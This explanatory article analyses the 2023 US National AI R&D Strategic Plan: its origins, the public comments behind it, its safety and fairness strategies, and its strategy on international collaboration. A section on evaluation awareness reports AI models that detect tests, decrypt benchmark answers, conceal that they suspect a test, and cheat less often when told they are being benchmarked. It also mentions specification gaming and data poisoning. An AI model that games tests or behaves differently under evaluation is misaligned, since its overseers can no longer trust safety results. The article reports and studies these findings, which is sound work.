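# The 2023 Update of the US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

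## What the plan is and how it was written

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is the US government's guide to the artificial intelligence (AI) research that federal agencies should fund. The White House released it on 23 May 2023, and it is the third plan in a series that began in 2016. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), describes the plan as a roadmap for federal investment in AI research and development. The plan has nine priorities, or "strategies", each with several "lines of effort" on open research problems.

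The plan has no budget and imposes no requirements on companies, so its effect depends on what agencies do with it. By law, the committee behind the plan must also propose a coordinated AI budget each year to the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the President's spending request. Congress then decides what to fund. Federal priorities matter a great deal in American science because the government funds 41 percent of the country's basic research, according to a National Science Board figure cited in the plan.

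The plan deliberately leaves regulation and governance to other federal documents and names two. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper from October 2022, lists five protections for people affected by automated systems. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Neither document is binding. However, Strategy 3 of the plan does call for research into how to govern AI, and it suggests exploring review boards that would steer researchers away from projects with a risk of harm and no clear benefit.

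### The authors and the law

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President, released the plan. It is formally a report of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate science policy, and of the council's Select Committee on AI. Arati Prabhakar, then the director of OSTP, chaired both the council and the committee. Twenty-seven officials drafted the plan, drawn from 14 agencies and offices that included the National Institutes of Health and the Missile Defense Agency. Two came from the State Department and ten from NIST, which had published its risk framework four months before the plan's release. That may help explain why the plan mentions the framework so often.

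The executive branch produced the first two plans on its own initiative. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in force since 1 January 2021, made the plan a legal requirement. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, an interagency committee had two years from that date to develop a strategic plan and must update it "not less than every 3 years". The first deadline was therefore 1 January 2023, and the government missed it by nearly five months. In *OSTP's Continuing Work on AI Technology*, Parker and Richardson (2022) still referred to a "2022 Strategic Plan". Lynne Parker was then the head of the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI work from within OSTP. Counting from the release, the next update was due by May 2026. The Trump administration started on a replacement in April 2025, with the National Science Foundation's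 *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2025).

Congress also prescribed what the plan should contain: goals, priorities and metrics for seven tasks. Agencies are to

- pick out the research areas that need federal leadership;
- fund interdisciplinary work over the long term;
- support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias questions;
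- provide data sets;
- provide computing facilities;
- coordinate education and training; and
- coordinate a network of AI research institutes.

Five of the nine strategies (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7) match an item on this list fairly directly. International collaboration, the subject of the new Strategy 9, is not on the list, but the Act includes it among the topics on which a separate committee should advise the President.

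The plan ends with a page of seven metrics, which it describes as an initial set. Four cover federal spending on AI research, spending on AI education, programmes that several agencies run together, and AI testbeds in a federal inventory. The other three cover investment in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared supply of computing power and data for researchers, along with its users and its data sets. In May 2023 the NAIRR existed only as a task force's proposal, so there was nothing yet to count for three of the seven metrics. A larger weakness is that all seven track money, programmes, facilities and their use. None measures whether AI systems have become safer or fairer, which is the stated aim of two of the plan's strategies.

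### From seven strategies to nine

The first plan came out in October 2016, in the last months of the Obama administration, alongside a better-publicised White House report on the future of AI. A task force of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across agencies, drafted the plan. It had seven strategies and closed with two recommendations, according to the Computing Research Association's *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016). The government was to develop a framework for carrying out the first six strategies and study how to sustain a healthy AI research workforce.

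Two years later, officials asked the public whether the plan needed revising, in NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018). President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, and the revised plan followed that June. According to NITRD's page on *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), universities, nonprofit organisations and technology companies had affirmed every part of the 2016 version and asked for more attention to making AI trustworthy and to working with the private sector. Strategy 8, on public-private partnerships, was a response to the second request. FEDmanager's *White House Updates AI Strategy* reported that OSTP had in mind a three-way collaboration of government, industry and research universities.

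The White House changed parties before each update, but the Republican administration kept all seven existing strategies in 2019, and the Democratic administration kept all eight in 2023. The table describes the nine current strategies in plain words. Its last column compares the 2023 headings with the 2019 headings and, for the first seven strategies, the 2023 summaries with the 2016 summaries.

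| Strategy | In plain words | In the plan since | What differs in the 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term investment | Fund basic AI research that may take years to pay off | 2016 | Heading now specifies "fundamental and responsible" research; summary adds the risks of generative AI |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Learn how people and AI systems can work well together | 2016 | Same heading; summary adds human misuse of AI |
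| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Find ways to reduce the harm AI can do to people and society | 2016 | Same heading; summary adds equity |
| 4. Safety and security | Learn how to test AI systems and protect them from attack | 2016 | Same heading; summary drops the 2016 premise that assurance would come before widespread use |
| 5. Shared data and environments | Give more researchers good data and places to train and test AI | 2016 | Same heading; summary adds "equitable results" |
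| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Develop common ways to measure AI systems | 2016 | Heading has "systems" in place of "technologies"; summary adds the Blueprint and the NIST framework |
| 7. Workforce | Work out what skills the country needs | 2016 | Same heading; summary widens from AI researchers to an "AI-ready workforce" |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | Pool effort with companies, universities and others | 2019 | Same heading |
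| 9. International collaboration | Choose and coordinate joint research with other countries | 2023 | New |

Six of the eight inherited headings match those of 2019 word for word. The two adjectives added to Strategy 1 are an important change because that strategy covers basic research of every kind, from robotics to computer chips. Its 2016 summary mentioned investment to "drive discovery and insight". The 2023 summary mentions responsible innovation for the public good, so responsibility now applies to the whole research budget and no longer just to Strategies 3 and 4.

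### What the public asked for

OSTP invited public comment on the plan from 2 February to 4 March 2022 through its *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022). The notice, which the American Economic Association (2022) posted on its forum, invited suggestions for adding, removing or modifying strategies. OSTP pointed respondents to subjects including equity, climate change, healthcare, privacy, civil liberties and the unequal treatment of demographic groups. It also invited comments on international cooperation in AI research, so OSTP had itself raised the theme of Strategy 9 more than a year before the plan came out.

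Officials accepted written comments of up to ten pages and held two online sessions, on 23 and 25 February, where each speaker had three minutes. NITRD announced the sessions in *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022). The organisers said they wanted to reach groups "too often left out of the conversation".

Most of the more than 60 written responses touched on Strategy 3 or Strategy 4, and the National Science and Technology Council took this as a sign that academia, industry and the public all gave higher priority to AI that is safe, transparent and fair. A self-selected group this small is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The council describes the respondents as researchers, research organisations, professional societies, civil society organisations and individuals. It does not mention companies, although technology companies were among the contributors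 in 2019. People who already work on ethics and safety were also the most likely to answer a notice that emphasised equity and civil liberties.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in its *RFI Response* (2022), endorsed all eight strategies of 2019 and proposed changes to all but the one on shared data. On Strategy 1, it complained that developers kept building larger neural networks to improve accuracy, without regard to energy use and climate. It wanted social and ethical values at the core of research, including the choice of what to study. The 2023 plan meets much of this request. Strategy 1 has the word "responsible" in its heading and includes a line of effort on sustainable computing, under which researchers would weigh environmental impact equally with performance.

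The institute also wanted government support for certification, so that outsiders could tell whether a company complied with a standard. One of its models was LEED, the voluntary rating scheme for green buildings. The final Strategy 6 also cites LEED as an example of a voluntary programme that builds trust. This may reflect the institute's influence, but LEED is a common enough example that the drafters could have thought of it themselves. The plan stops short of the institute's request, since it calls for research that would make certification feasible but does not propose a certification scheme.

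Elsewhere the institute had less success. Under Strategy 2 it asked whom AI systems should serve, since a system designed for one user may work against everyone else. The final Strategy 2 leaves that question unanswered and deals mainly with how well teams of people and machines perform. Under Strategy 8 the institute argued for including rival powers such as China in international forums where appropriate, because competition between military adversaries could push both sides into unsafe technology. Strategy 9 takes nearly the opposite position. It urges caution about talks with "adversaries and competitors" and calls for allies to help keep advanced AI tools out of their hands.

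The second submission came from the US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. *Comments in Response to RFI* (2022), whose lead author was Jeanna Matthews, likewise supported all eight strategies and asked for a focus on the third and fourth. The committee wanted AI defined as broadly as possible, to include any automated decision-making, arguing that a simple formula that wrongly denies someone a loan does the same damage as a complex one. It got most of this in an endnote that lists several federal definitions, adds the Blueprint's wider notion of automated systems, and applies the plan's priorities to all of them.

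The committee's boldest proposal was to rank AI systems in tiers by their effect on people, regardless of the company's size or the algorithm's complexity. Systems that bear on life and liberty, and those used in hiring, housing or credit, would face the strictest demands, including independent verification, audit trails and a review of past failures. The plan contains no such tiers. Holding systems to different standards is a regulator's job, and the drafters had ruled regulation out. The plan does keep the research side of the proposal. Strategy 6 includes a line of effort on auditing, which treats how to audit AI systems effectively and at scale as an unsolved problem.

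Besides formal comments, the plan drew on earlier reports by the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range research goals in computer science. The plan cites the consortium's 2019 roadmap for AI research when it calls for shared stores of machine-readable knowledge, and a consortium report on autonomous systems when it discusses how to test teams of people and machines. The consortium also reprinted Parker and Richardson's call for comments on its blog.

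### How much changed

Journalists saw little new in the update. In *White House unveils new efforts to guide federally backed research*, an Associated Press report, Madhani (2023) called it a "tweak" that put more emphasis on working with allies. In *Get Ready for Team America* (2023), the technology news site The Register found no "enormous changes" and said the strategies were largely the same as under the previous administration.

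The National Science and Technology Council said it kept the 2019 strategies because they remained broadly valid, a conclusion it based on an evaluation within government and on the public responses. The document also reuses text from both earlier plans. The Council's reason is sound, but a heading such as "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" could stay valid through almost any change in the technology, so keeping the headings is weak evidence about the research priorities beneath them.

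Those priorities changed late in the process. Comments closed on 4 March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) to a mass audience. By May 2023 the plan discussed generative AI under several strategies. Strategy 1 names GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. It notes that such models "hallucinate", or make things up, and repeat biases from the internet text used to train them, and it calls for theoretical work on how generative AI functions. Strategy 3 calls for research on harmful outputs and on how the technology will affect workplaces.

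The public had no chance to comment on these passages. The council describes no second round of consultation, and the Act did not require one. The committee must take outside views "into consideration" but need not show anyone a draft. Some respondents had anticipated part of the problem. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, for example, warned in its submission that increasingly general-purpose systems, spreading across many sectors at once, could make catastrophic harm more likely. On the day of the release, OSTP invited new comments on AI risks, but for a broader national AI strategy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2023) said it would also use the 2022 responses for that strategy.

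## What the plan says about trustworthy and safe AI

"Trustworthy AI" is the plan's umbrella term for AI that is safe, secure, reliable, understandable, accountable, fair and protective of privacy. Most of the research on these qualities falls under Strategies 2, 3, 4 and 6. Strategy 4, on safety and security, takes up only two pages.

### How much testing is enough

The National Science and Technology Council borrowed its definitions for Strategy 4 from a workshop report on AI trustworthiness. Safety means mitigating new harm that a system produces, and security means monitoring the system's integrity. For example, a driverless car that misreads a stop sign has a safety problem if the sign is faded and a security problem if a vandal has put stickers on it. The definition of security is narrower than the research the plan goes on to describe, most of which aims to prevent attacks as well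 as notice them.

The central question of Strategy 4 is how much testing is enough to deploy a system that is non-deterministic or not fully explainable. A non-deterministic system can respond differently to the same input, so it may fail a test today that it passed yesterday. When engineers cannot explain how a system works, they have little basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations. Large language models usually have both properties.

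NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of 2016 and its successor, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), both start from the premise that an AI system needs assurance of safe, controlled operation before widespread use. The 2023 update treats this requirement as a research question. That fairly describes the science, since nobody knew how to provide such assurance for a large language model, but it is weaker as a principle.

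Some of the research under Strategy 4 aims to provide evidence that ordinary testing cannot. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. The council wants verification techniques for AI, along with programming languages and compilers for building more robust systems. It also suggests combining neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer writes explicit code to meet a specification. However, a proof is only as useful as its specification, and engineers cannot specify that a chatbot must give harmless advice as precisely as they can specify an aircraft's minimum altitude.

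AI is often part of a larger system, such as a power grid or a hospital, and components that work well separately can fail in combination. The council therefore wants methods to verify each component in the setting where it will operate and then evaluate the whole system. It also wants more researchers to have access to the largest models, because few organisations can afford to run them and look for faults.

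The 2019 plan describes attacks that make an AI system do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing, and the 2023 update includes all three. To make a system do the wrong thing, an attacker alters an image or a sound so slightly that people don't notice but the system misreads it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the system's training data. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private information from its training data.

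To defend AI systems, the council recommends research on red teaming, in which trusted partners act as attackers, and on mathematical modelling of the risks. It also wants protection for the AI supply chain. Developers rely on a small number of software tools, so an attacker who compromised one could reach many systems at once.

### Long-term risk in the three plans

Strategy 4 also has three sentences on long-term risk. The council warns of the existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, that comes with developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) "through self-modifying AI or other means". AGI is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The council adds that society may come to depend on AI so deeply that large failures become impossible to predict, and that AI systems may meet a numerical target without doing the intended task,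 which is called specification gaming. It says that these risks are hard to quantify and need more research, but it proposes no programme for that research and assigns it to no agency.

The 2016 plan was more specific. It has a subsection on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which considers software that might eventually rewrite itself. NITRD's task force called for research on four topics:

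- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system's behaviour remains consistent with its designers' original goals;
- confinement strategies, which prevent the release of a system while people are still evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers the values, goals or intentions of its users; and
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification.

The 2019 plan repeats this passage word for word. It also calls for ways to test the safety of "increasingly powerful systems" and for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment" of AI safe. The 2023 plan lists nearly the same stages but replaces "containment" with "monitoring". This is a substantial change, because monitoring a system means watching what it does rather than limiting what it can reach. The council gave no reason for the new wording.

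The 2023 update dropped all four research topics. The closest surviving item is a brief mention, under security, of the need for "metrics for goal alignment". There was interest in the subject outside government. In 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had told OSTP that value alignment was an important open research area.

The update is more open about risk, though. Strategy 4 in the earlier plans discusses self-modifying software without explaining what might go wrong, while the 2023 version explicitly mentions existential risk. This was a notable step for the White House, since a companion report to the 2016 plan had concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes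 that report at length. For a research plan, however, the lost detail matters more than the added openness, because an agency could have turned the 2016 list into a call for proposals and the 2023 passage offers nothing so concrete.

The passage is odd in two other ways. It classes specification gaming as a long-term risk, although the 2016 plan listed a closely related problem, "goal misspecification", among the ordinary challenges of building AI. Strategy 4 also associates reaching AGI with existential risk, yet Strategy 1 does not mention that risk when it sets out research priorities that "aim toward the vision of general-purpose AI systems". General-purpose AI need not be as capable as a person, but it is a step toward AGI.

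### Fairness, privacy and human oversight

Strategy 3 draws heavily on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The council took its description of risk from the NIST framework, in which a risk may be long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, widespread or local, and severe or mild. The Blueprint supplied principles for researchers to turn into design goals and system requirements. Its five protections correspond closely to the plan's research topics, although the plan itself does not pair them.

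| Protection in the Blueprint | Related research in the plan |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Testing and verification before deployment (Strategy 4); standard tests (Strategy 6) |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Tools to find and reduce bias in data sets (Strategy 3) |
| Data privacy | Ways to analyse data without exposing personal details (Strategy 3) |
| Notice and explanation | Explanations that make sense to the people who need them (Strategy 3) |
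| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | How people and AI systems should share and hand over control (Strategy 2) |

Fairness is difficult partly because its mathematical definitions conflict. If two groups of borrowers default at different rates, a lender's risk score generally cannot indicate the same chance of default in both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Someone has to choose which definition to use, and the council concludes that research must cover the institutions that make such choices as well as the algorithms. It also notes that an AI system may be biased compared with a perfect one and still do better than the human decision-makers it would replace.

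The council treats explaining a model's decisions as a problem of communication as well as computer science. Even if engineers work out why a model rejected an application, the applicant may not understand their answer, and people tend to overestimate how clearly they express themselves. The plan also lists several privacy techniques, including homomorphic encryption, which lets computers process data while it is encrypted, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide individuals.

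The council suggests exploring ethics boards for AI research, which would resemble the institutional review boards that approve studies on human subjects. It also mentions drug trials and the monitoring of medical devices after approval as possible models for AI governance.

Many AI policies rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the system does. Strategy 2 warns that early research found this safeguard does not always catch errors, even though it can make a system look more robust and fair. This is also relevant to the Blueprint's fifth protection, because someone who appeals from an algorithm to an official gains little if the official simply accepts the algorithm's answer. The council therefore wants controlled experiments with real users, and "recorders" that let investigators reconstruct what went wrong when a team of people and machines fails.

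The plan discusses foundation models mainly in Strategy 1. These large models learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data, and developers can adapt them to many uses. The council wants researchers to reduce fabrication and bias in the models, make them resistant to attack, explain their outputs, protect privacy in their training data and design safeguards into them. Strategy 4, which covers safety, does not mention generative AI or language models because the late additions on generative AI went into other strategies, even though these systems had just made safety a public issue.

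### Standards, tests and audits

Strategy 6 is the practical counterpart to Strategy 4. Its list of qualities to measure (validity, reliability, safety, security, resilience, privacy, interpretability and bias) closely follows the one in NIST's framework. The council observes that work on AI standards has outpaced work on benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems. Most existing benchmarks measure a system's accuracy or speed, and few measure its trustworthiness.

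Even accuracy can be the wrong measure of an AI system. The plan gives the example of a system that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. An operator cares about repair times and how often the equipment is available, and a highly accurate prediction may improve neither. The council also wants tests to show the conditions under which a system performs badly, so that users can avoid them.

The boldest proposal in Strategy 6, made in a single sentence, is that the federal government should validate tests created by independent researchers and collect them in a "catalog of approved tests" for models in use and in development. The plan does not name an agency to run the catalog or require developers to use it. Agencies could still give it some force through purchasing, because the council separately recommends that they write AI standards into their requests for proposals.

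Besides good audit methods, the council wants enough trained people to carry out audits, and offices in government and industry that can respond to the results. In an impact assessment, an organisation examines the likely effects of its own system. The council warns that without common standards, some organisations could use these assessments to hide harm.

### What agencies reported under Strategy 4

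The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) lists agency work under each strategy. Its Strategy 4 entries include work on detecting manipulated video and the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST. Three programmes are directly relevant to the problem of sufficient testing, but the report does not give funding figures for them.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, used its Assured Autonomy programme to demonstrate an AI system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near a runway. In eight test flights, the system raised no false alarms and missed no objects. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system is reliable. If the flights are treated as independent trials, a system that failed on 31 percent of flights would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing eight without a failure.

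NIST runs a public challenge called TrojAI for IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body. Contestants try to detect whether someone has contaminated a model's training data to give the model hidden behaviours. The challenge addresses the 2023 plan's concern about data poisoning but predates that plan. IARPA announced TrojAI in December 2018, according to the 2019 plan.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the programme closest to Strategy 4's central question, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Researchers who claim that a system meets a safety specification must support the claim with rigorous analysis, backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both. NSF put its investment at $10.9 million, and Cooper (2024), writing for the trade site Executive Gov, counted 11 projects. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on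 "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". This programme also predates the plan, since NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February of that year.

### Models that recognise tests

By 2026 AI developers had run into a problem that Strategy 4 does not address. Their models often detect that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

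*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model performed on a benchmark that measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The plan's catalogue of approved tests could add to this risk, because answers to public benchmarks leak into papers and websites, and an official list would make the tests better known.

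Developers now report evaluation awareness in their system cards, which describe a new model's test results and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always say when it suspected a test. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

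It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. The forum user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the first line of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small, and peralice describes it as very tentative, but it suggests that a model can look more honest in a test than it is. It also shows that specification gaming, which the plan lists as a long-term risk, was already happening.

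OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. A safety test can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use, and testers cannot correct for the error until they know which it is.

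Developers do not always publish that information. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers linked a specific choice the model made to its awareness of being tested, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The card gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

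Strategy 4's question of how much testing is enough is therefore still open, and it has become harder to answer. It assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. The plan's advice to keep monitoring systems after deployment has held up better. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, although the company reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

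### Present harms and catastrophic ones

The plan gives far more space to present harms than to catastrophic ones. It devotes four pages to Strategy 3 and three sentences to long-term risk, and none of the progress report's entries under Strategy 4 concerns AGI or self-modifying systems. A reader who worries mainly about catastrophe could reasonably conclude that the council mentioned the danger without pursuing it.

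The opposing view is that both kinds of harm call for much the same research. The White House took this position in 2016, when the companion report argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems already visible. Public comments collected by MIRI that year lend it some support. Stephen Smith, writing for a leading association of AI researchers, reported that most of them doubted the prospect of superintelligence, yet he called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had popularised the catastrophic scenario, wanted work on algorithms that take their objectives too literally, which is also a problem for ordinary products. Open Philanthropy's grant fits this view too, since it paid for general research on safe machine learning from a budget for advanced AI. Evaluation awareness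 strengthens the case, because a model that recognises tests could mislead an auditor looking for bias as easily as one looking for catastrophic behaviour.

The shared-research view is largely right about testing and assurance. But the 2016 report also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and the first plan followed through with its four topics. Some of these, such as value learning, have everyday uses. Research on values that survive self-modification does not, because everyday systems such as a bank's loan software do not rewrite themselves, and research on present harms is unlikely to produce such values as a by-product. This topic most needed its own place in a federal plan, and the 2023 update removed it.

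## The new strategy on international collaboration

In Strategy 9, the National Science and Technology Council calls for a "principled and coordinated approach" to AI research with other countries. It notes that researchers published about twice as many AI papers in 2020 as in 2010, and that the work came from a wider range of countries. The United States still spends more on research than any other nation, but no country leads in every area of science, and competitors are trying to catch up. The council wants the United States to remain "a central hub" of AI research, which requires foreign talent, data and facilities.

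This is an argument from national interest. It helps explain why the council favours cooperation and also wants to limit it.

### The four lines of effort

The council wants to build a global culture of trustworthy AI through joint research with "likeminded nations" on qualities such as fairness, security and transparency. Nine of the ten attributes it lists for trustworthy AI come from an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020, and the council added the tenth, "advancing equity".

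The council also wants the United States to keep leading in international bodies, and it cites two earlier successes. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI that urges governments to invest in research. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum for governments and experts, launched in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

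The next line of effort covers shared systems, standards and frameworks. The council cites a 2020 declaration in which the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to cooperate on AI research, and a 2021 commitment by the leaders of the Quad (the United States, India, Australia and Japan) to contact groups on technical standards. One group covers advanced communications and AI, including the research needed before standards can be written. The council suggests that countries could issue joint calls for proposals and share computing facilities. Sharing data is harder because countries protect sensitive information to different standards, so the council wants research on ways to move data across borders without compromising its security or ownership.

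To promote the exchange of people and ideas, the council would add AI tracks to existing programmes, such as Fulbright scholarships and science fellowships at embassies. It also suggests an international version of the scheme through which federal agencies swap staff with universities and state governments. These ideas are cheap, since most of the programmes already exist. But the council also hopes that exchanges will "attract and retain top AI R&D talent", and a partner country may be less keen on exchanges that take away its best researchers.

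Under the last heading, AI for global benefit, the council proposes investing with "values-aligned countries" in AI for health, natural disasters, pollution and food production.

Every partnership the council names predates the plan. The OECD recommendation, the Global Partnership and the declaration with Britain all date from the first Trump administration. The plan gives no lead agency or deadline for its newer ideas, such as joint computing facilities.

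### How a joint programme works

One of the council's examples is a 2022 agreement between NSF and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. NSF, in *Announcing Collaboration Opportunities in Responsible and Equitable AI*, invited proposals under the following procedure:

1. American and Australian researchers write one proposal for a single research programme, with a separate budget for each side.
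2. CSIRO checks that the proposal fits one of its "missions", or national priorities. NSF returns without review any proposal that lacks CSIRO's letter of approval.
3. NSF carries out its usual merit review, with CSIRO representatives as observers.
4. NSF pays the American researchers, up to $600,000 per project over three years, and CSIRO pays the Australians, up to A$850,000.

Each agency can therefore block a project, and each keeps control of its own money. In February 2023, NSF announced the first three projects, with $1.8 million for the American teams, the maximum for three projects. One team set out to allocate water, vaccines and refuelling stations fairly, and another is studying how biased data distorts disease forecasts. Three more projects followed in November 2023. CSIRO's *NSF AI Research* puts the combined investment in all six at A$9.6 million.

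The council also recommends "grand challenges", which are competitions to solve a difficult problem. Its example is a pair of American and British contests on privacy technology, which concerns how to share sensitive data. Contestants worked on federated learning, in which several organisations each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. The teams had to detect suspicious payments across many banks or forecast a person's risk of infection in a pandemic. They used artificial data, so no real customer or patient was at risk. The UK government counted 76 entries in *Winners announced in first phase of UK-U.S. privacy-enhancing technologies prize challenges*.

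In the final phase, red teams tried to recover the private data from the leading entries. According to the White House (2023), which announced the winners in March 2023, the entries' resistance to these attacks determined who won. The two countries ran separate contests and offered a combined $1.6 million in prizes.

The council wrote two months later that the collaboration had "already demonstrated success", but the red teams' results were less favorable. NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* includes a summary by the top red team in the American contest, from ETH Zurich. The team found attacks that could expose, with near-perfect accuracy, a bank's private label on an account. It also concluded that the pandemic entries had little practical value, because they did no better than more private models trained locally. Rutgers University's team, which won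 the American prize for financial crime, reported no significant loss of accuracy compared with pooling the data. Both teams were describing their own work, so neither account is conclusive. The contests attracted strong teams, but they did not show that governments could safely start sharing sensitive data.

### Open exchange and closed doors

The council wants shared data and joint facilities. It also wants allies to help "restrict competitors and adversarial nations from gaining access" to advanced AI tools that are critical to national security, a request oddly placed under the heading of AI for global benefit.

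The two aims are compatible up to a point. Researchers can share a method for testing a model without sharing the model, and federated learning aims to let them use each other's data without exchanging it. But a joint computing facility is an advanced AI tool, so the partners must decide who may use it. Restriction also has limits in basic research, because scientists normally publish their results and a rival can read them even if its own scientists did not work on the project.

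The council gives agencies very little help in deciding which collaborations are too risky. Agencies "should evaluate the risks" of joint research in countries that may reject democratic values or disregard human rights, and give "careful consideration" to the benefits and risks of talking to adversaries and competitors. The chapter contains no test, threshold or list of countries, and it does not assign the decision to anyone. It does not name China or any other rival.

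Suppose an NSF official receives a proposal for a study with a Chinese university on how to find faults in language models. The work could make everyone's models safer, but it could also help a competitor improve its own. Strategy 9 includes both considerations but no guidance on how to weigh them. Its terms are also vague. "Competitors" could include friendly countries whose companies compete with American ones, and a government with a poor human rights record may still be a security partner. The council separately encourages research with countries that do little AI research, but does not say whether the same caution applies to them.

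This vagueness has a reasonable defence. A weather agency and a weapons laboratory face different risks, and a published list of unsuitable partners would cause diplomatic trouble and soon go out of date. Agencies also had to follow other rules, including export controls and requirements that researchers disclose foreign funding. But Strategy 9 does not mention export controls, and it refers to disclosure only as a subject for further thought. A short explanation of how the existing rules applied to AI research would have made the chapter much more useful.

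Those rules can have serious consequences. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 over claims that they had not sufficiently disclosed foreign funding. The dispute is not specific to AI, but it gives universities a reason to avoid foreign partners even when the rules allow collaboration.

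### What agencies reported under Strategy 9

In its 2024 progress report, the National Science and Technology Council marks 12 of 21 agencies as active under Strategy 9. The Council says the report emphasises work since the 2023 plan, but only a few of the international projects clearly began after May 2023. The table lists examples with reasonably clear timing.

| Activity | Agency | Timing |
|---|---|---|
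| AI for road transport, with six countries | Federal Highway Administration | New: fiscal year 2024 |
| Quarterly exchanges with Sweden on protecting critical infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security | New: 2024 |
| Framework for joint AI research with Italy | NSF | New: 2024 |
| International summit on AI in health care | Department of Veterans Affairs | Existing: second annual summit in September 2023 |
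| AI for weather and climate prediction, with South Korea | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Existing: workshop in 2022, later renewed and expanded |
| Responsible and equitable AI, with Australia | NSF | Existing: call for proposals in 2022 |
| Privacy prize challenge, with the United Kingdom | NIST and NSF | Existing: finished in March 2023 |
| Scientific exchange with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment | National Nuclear Security Administration | Existing: under a 1958 defence agreement |

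Some entries have only a loose connection to the strategy. NSF lists a programme in computational neuroscience because some people see the subject as an inspiration for AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs reports that the Australian Army and the Canadian Parliament have expressed interest in its training platform.

Projects that were already under way are not results of the plan, though they can still be valuable. In one, DARPA worked with an Interpol group on software that helps investigators tell AI-generated images from pictures of real victims in seconds, whereas a manual review can take up to an hour. The council also offers no way to measure what Strategy 9 added, since none of the plan's seven metrics covers international research.

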